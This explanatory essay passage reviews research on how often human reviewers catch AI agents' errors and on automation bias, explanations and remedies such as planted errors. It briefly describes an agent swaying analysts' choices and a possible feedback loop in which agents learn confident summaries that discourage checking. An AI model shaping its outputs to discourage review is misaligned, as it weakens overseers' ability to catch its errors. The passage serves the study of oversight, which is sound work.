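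A decision may still fall under Article 22 if the reviewer just quickly clicks "approve". According to the World Economic Forum, regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the system and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data. A reviewer who can't overrule the system also has a catch rate of zero, so the review rule requires nearly the same thing.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, but a draft compromise among member states did not include the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the campaign group EDRi. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package but the European Parliament had not. The existing text therefore still stands. Article 22 protects individuals, so it does not cover a payment to Harlow Seating,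 which is a company. It would normally apply if an agent rejected a person's loan application without any human involvement.

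## How well human reviewers catch errors

The 60% catch rate in the review rule was an invented figure. Researchers who have measured how well people check AI agents' work have mostly found lower rates. This matters for the fifth premise, that people catch enough of the remaining errors at an acceptable cost. The reason people miss errors also matters, because more time can help a rushed reviewer but may not help one who trusts the software too much.

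### Why a reviewer misses an error

The accountant might approve the $4,800 payment to Harlow Storage even though the purchase order names Harlow Seating. There are at least four possible reasons, including automation bias, which means trusting the machine over the evidence.

| Cause | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | She sees both names but assumes the agent had a reason | Tell her that a colleague prepared the payment |
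| Fatigue | It is her 180th review of the day and she has stopped reading the names | Show her the payment first thing in the morning |
| Lack of expertise | She doesn't know that the two suppliers are separate companies | Give the payment to someone who knows them |
| Lack of time | She has twenty seconds and looks only at the amount | Give her five minutes |

These causes can combine, since a tired or rushed accountant has more reason to rely on the agent.

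In 1983, long before language models, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, linked automation bias to complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works, and explained both by how people direct their attention.

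### When people know that an AI did the work

One experiment came close to isolating automation bias. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. Everything else was the same, so the label must account for any difference between the groups. The news site Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers in Greece took part. In the example it describes, the ticked answers added up to eight points, but the mark was five.

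In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, teachers reviewed marks labelled as coming from either an AI or a colleague. They corrected lenient marks at similar rates under both labels, but corrected harsh marks less often when they thought an AI had given them. This widened the gap between their revised mark and the right one by 22%. The effect is modest and wouldn't on its own make a careful reviewer miss most errors.

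Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. These subgroup differences are less certain than the main result, but they are a reason not to assume that the most technically confident person in the accounts department is the best reviewer.

People can also make a machine's output worse by changing it. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, in which 292 students at ETH, a technical university, predicted how well other people had done in a maths test. The students saw only short personal profiles and an estimate from either a statistical model or other people. The researchers had matched the two sets of estimates to be almost identical. Students changed the model's estimates less often than the human ones, and their changes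 lowered accuracy overall. They were also less likely to change an estimate when its error was large, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes.

A short profile gives few clues about which estimates are wrong, so the students had little basis for their changes. An accountant who can compare a supplier number with the purchase order has a much better basis for correcting it. The experiment is more relevant to an agent's forecasts, such as which customers will pay late.

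Some experts trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, which did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own assessments. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes a related experiment in which fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence in their own information. A reviewer who made this mistake when checking payments would stop too many correct ones.

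### People checking agents

Three experiments measured how often people catch the errors of AI agents.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had people write small Python programs with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge answers that a web-browsing agent had already produced.

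| Experiment | Reviewers | Error to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A dangerous command in one permission request | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew at least basic Python | A defect in code that had passed the automatic tests | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 employees of a large technology company | A wrong answer to a research question | 39–65%, depending on the display |

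Anthropic's testers had little at stake because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Someone protecting a real company's database would probably do better. Anthropic was also making the case for its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of these, or about 5%. Using both would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the check's, so people seem to have had particular trouble with the commands the software missed, which are the ones a reviewer is there to catch.

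In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, each participant did six tasks, two of which contained a silent defect, one that the automatic tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers how sure they are won't identify the bad reviews. Asking how thoroughly they checked may work a little better, since thoroughness ratings averaged 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't.

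Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Expertise doesn't guarantee a good review. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia professor who develops AI for healthcare, told Fortune (2026) that he had submitted a paper with a reference that an AI tool had invented.

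Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that slower review catches more defects.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. In an earlier part of their research, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

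*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a longer collaboration between one person and several agents in a laboratory. Over three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. An agent may have corrected some errors before the person had a chance to, so these figures aren't catch rates in the usual sense. The agents tended to diagnose problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. In an accounts department, the equivalent would be for software to check supplier numbers and an accountant to check whether an order of forty chairs makes sense for an office of twelve people.

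People also follow agents on decisions that have no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy with the help of a coding agent. At each of four choices of method, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

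Both options were reasonable, so none of these analysts missed an error. But if the agent had favoured a bad option, a reviewer who had adopted its arguments might well have defended that option. The written justifications would have looked like independent judgement to an auditor.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. None of these studies tested accountants reviewing supplier payments. Still, the results suggest that a company should not assume its reviewers will catch 60% of errors. In the example behind the review rule, that rate made review worthwhile when the possible loss exceeded $417. The threshold would rise to about $640 at a 39% catch rate and about $1,840 at 13.6%. Even a poor reviewer can be worth paying for when the possible loss is large enough.

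### Whether explanations help

An obvious way to improve review is to have the AI explain its recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Harvard Business School, tested this with 228 evaluators who screened 48 real entries to a competition for ideas on health equity. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

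Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those without it. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, found that explanations didn't change how often evaluators followed the AI on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave an explanation. This held for both experts and non-experts.

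In the 2025 papers, AI recommendations improved screening decisions with or without explanations, and the explanations added no further benefit. In a revised version, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with explanations did not, partly because evaluators became less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. Decisions counted as right if they matched the view of an expert panel, which could itself have misjudged an unusual idea.

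Other results are similar but weaker. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers later revised their paper to say that the differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). An eye-tracking experiment, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), found that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to check, although people accepted the AI's advice about as often as before.

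Language models may react differently to this kind of material. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models checked other models' work on compliance tasks. Detailed accounts of how the work was done made some of them reject correct work, but didn't make them miss errors. Replacing the accountant with a second model could therefore lead to fewer missed errors but more false alarms.

Better displays don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In a test with twelve people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

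Showing reviewers source records, such as the purchase order with the right supplier number, seems likely to help them catch errors, but none of these experiments tested it on payments.

### Twenty errors in a thousand items

When errors are rare, most of the items a human reviewer flags can be correct, as with the judge model. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct items. She finds 14 errors, misses 6 and raises 49 false alarms, so fewer than one in four of the items she flags are wrong.

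The review still lowers the error rate among approved items from 2% to about 0.6%, if someone handles the false alarms correctly. If the reviewer changes correct items herself, she may introduce new errors. Changing 14 of the 49 from right to wrong would cancel out the gain, which is roughly what went wrong for the students who adjusted the estimates.

Human review becomes less efficient as the agent improves. If only 2 items in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer finds one or two errors and still raises about 50 false alarms. At $5 a review, each error found costs about $3,600, compared with $360 before. This assumes she stays equally alert, which may require higher pay. Knowledge at Wharton describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Some companies may then be better off relying on the AI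 alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers engaged.

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, up from an earlier figure of 93% that Resilient Cyber quotes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that approving so often leads over time to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

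A high approval rate doesn't prove such fatigue, because most requests are probably harmless. The reviewer in the example approves 937 of 1,000 items, or about 94%, while catching most of the errors. A reviewer who approves 97% could have flagged 14 errors and 16 correct items, or one error and 29 correct items. The catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

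### Are people and AI better together?

The best-known evidence on this question predates most AI agents. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. Working together tended to reduce performance when making decisions and improve it when creating content.

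Human help can still be useful, however. MIT Sloan reports that combinations of people and AI did well on tasks where people alone were better than the AI alone. For an invoice agent, this suggests that the accountant should take the kinds of cases she handles better, such as disputed deliveries, but should not be able to overrule the software's arithmetic.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the pessimistic average reflects experimental designs that paid too little attention to human learning. If people never learn which of their decisions were wrong, they can't work out when to trust the AI. That is a fair criticism, but many offices lack this feedback too, and a reviewer may never hear that a payment she approved was a duplicate.

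### The critics' case

Passi and Singh argue that the usual arrangements make reviewers likely to fail, as do Mitchell and colleagues. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent.

Passi and Singh argue that companies build agents to work with as little interruption as possible, while oversight needs points at which someone can stop and inspect the work. They observe that developers can add a confirmation prompt more easily than they can give a usable account of what the agent has done. Being able to pause an agent is of little use to someone who can't tell when to do it. They add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent.

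The experiments support much of this, especially the finding that people approve wrong results after seeing a plausible process. But they don't show that design is the main obstacle. Anthropic's testers missed clearly dangerous commands in plain view, and a purpose-built display did little to improve accuracy in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test.

The critics' boldest claim is that reviewing agents' work erodes the skill needed to review it. An accountant who only approves payments gets less practice at matching invoices, and a new employee may never learn how. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite evidence including studies of lost skills, people's own reports of declining attention, and initial findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

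Skill seems to matter, since the advanced programmers did much better than the beginners. There is less evidence that reviewing agents makes people lose it. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell during a session, but that looks like fatigue, which rest might cure. To measure loss of skill, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and compare them with people who kept doing the work themselves. None of the experiments described here did that.

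Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. They don't report a case of this happening.

Finally, the critics object to who gets blamed. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's announcement of an agent for ChatGPT, which told users "you're always in control". They argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should share responsibility with users. Reviewers should get the time, training and authority to do the job. This argument doesn't depend on whether skills erode. An employer who gives an accountant twenty seconds to check each payment is responsible for how many errors get caught.

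Optimists reply to the critics that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan they may not have followed. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give the optimists some support. After three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. This gain came within one session, though practice may explain some of it.

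### Remedies, and which of them researchers have tested

Asking people to review fewer actions is probably the most useful change. Anthropic's figures support it indirectly, since testers caught more early in a session than after 50 or more requests. In flagged sessions from real use, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the automatic check. But users weren't randomly assigned to either method, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. None of these studies directly tested the effect of fewer reviews by randomly varying the number per day and measuring the catch rate.

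A reviewer can also judge the case before seeing the agent's answer. The accountant might read the invoice and the purchase order and enter the supplier number herself before seeing that the agent chose 4417. Researchers have tested related methods on older decision aids. Mitchell and colleagues recommend these methods, but mention evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. The method also duplicates some work, so it makes most sense for large payments.

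Having reviewers judge first may not be enough when the agent can argue back. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial, the agent's lean raised by 53 percentage points the rate at which analysts abandoned a side they had already taken. This matters less for a supplier number, which the accountant can check against the order, than for a question such as whether a late delivery justifies a discount.

We can measure a reviewer's catch rate directly by planting errors, as long as the harness keeps them from reaching the bank. Anthropic's experiment used the same idea, so it works as a measurement. A precise estimate takes a fair number of errors, though. If an accountant catches 30 of 50, her true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%.

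It is less clear whether planted errors also make people more careful. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 50% of silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 9% when one correct task came in between. The 9% figure comes from a small sample of 11 tasks. If the pattern is real, a planted error would make a reviewer more careful only briefly, so a company would need to plant errors often.

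Time quotas can mean a minimum time for each review, a limit on reviews per hour, or compulsory breaks. Reviewers took longer on successful reviews and did worse as sessions went on, so quotas might plausibly help, but none of the experiments here compared results with and without one. A minimum time could also fail, because an accountant who must wait a minute before clicking "approve" may read her email instead of checking the work.

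Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs that a reviewer has stopped checking. Two of their measures are new proposals: whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise, and whether the agent's writing style changes as the reviewer tires. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who know what the software counts may also click for more information without reading it.

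Regular practice without the agent is the remedy for lost skill, but it is largely untested in this setting. An hour a week of matching invoices by hand would take 2.5% of a full-time clerk's hours. The company could test whether the practice is worth the time by having half of its clerks do it for six months and then comparing how many planted errors each half catches.
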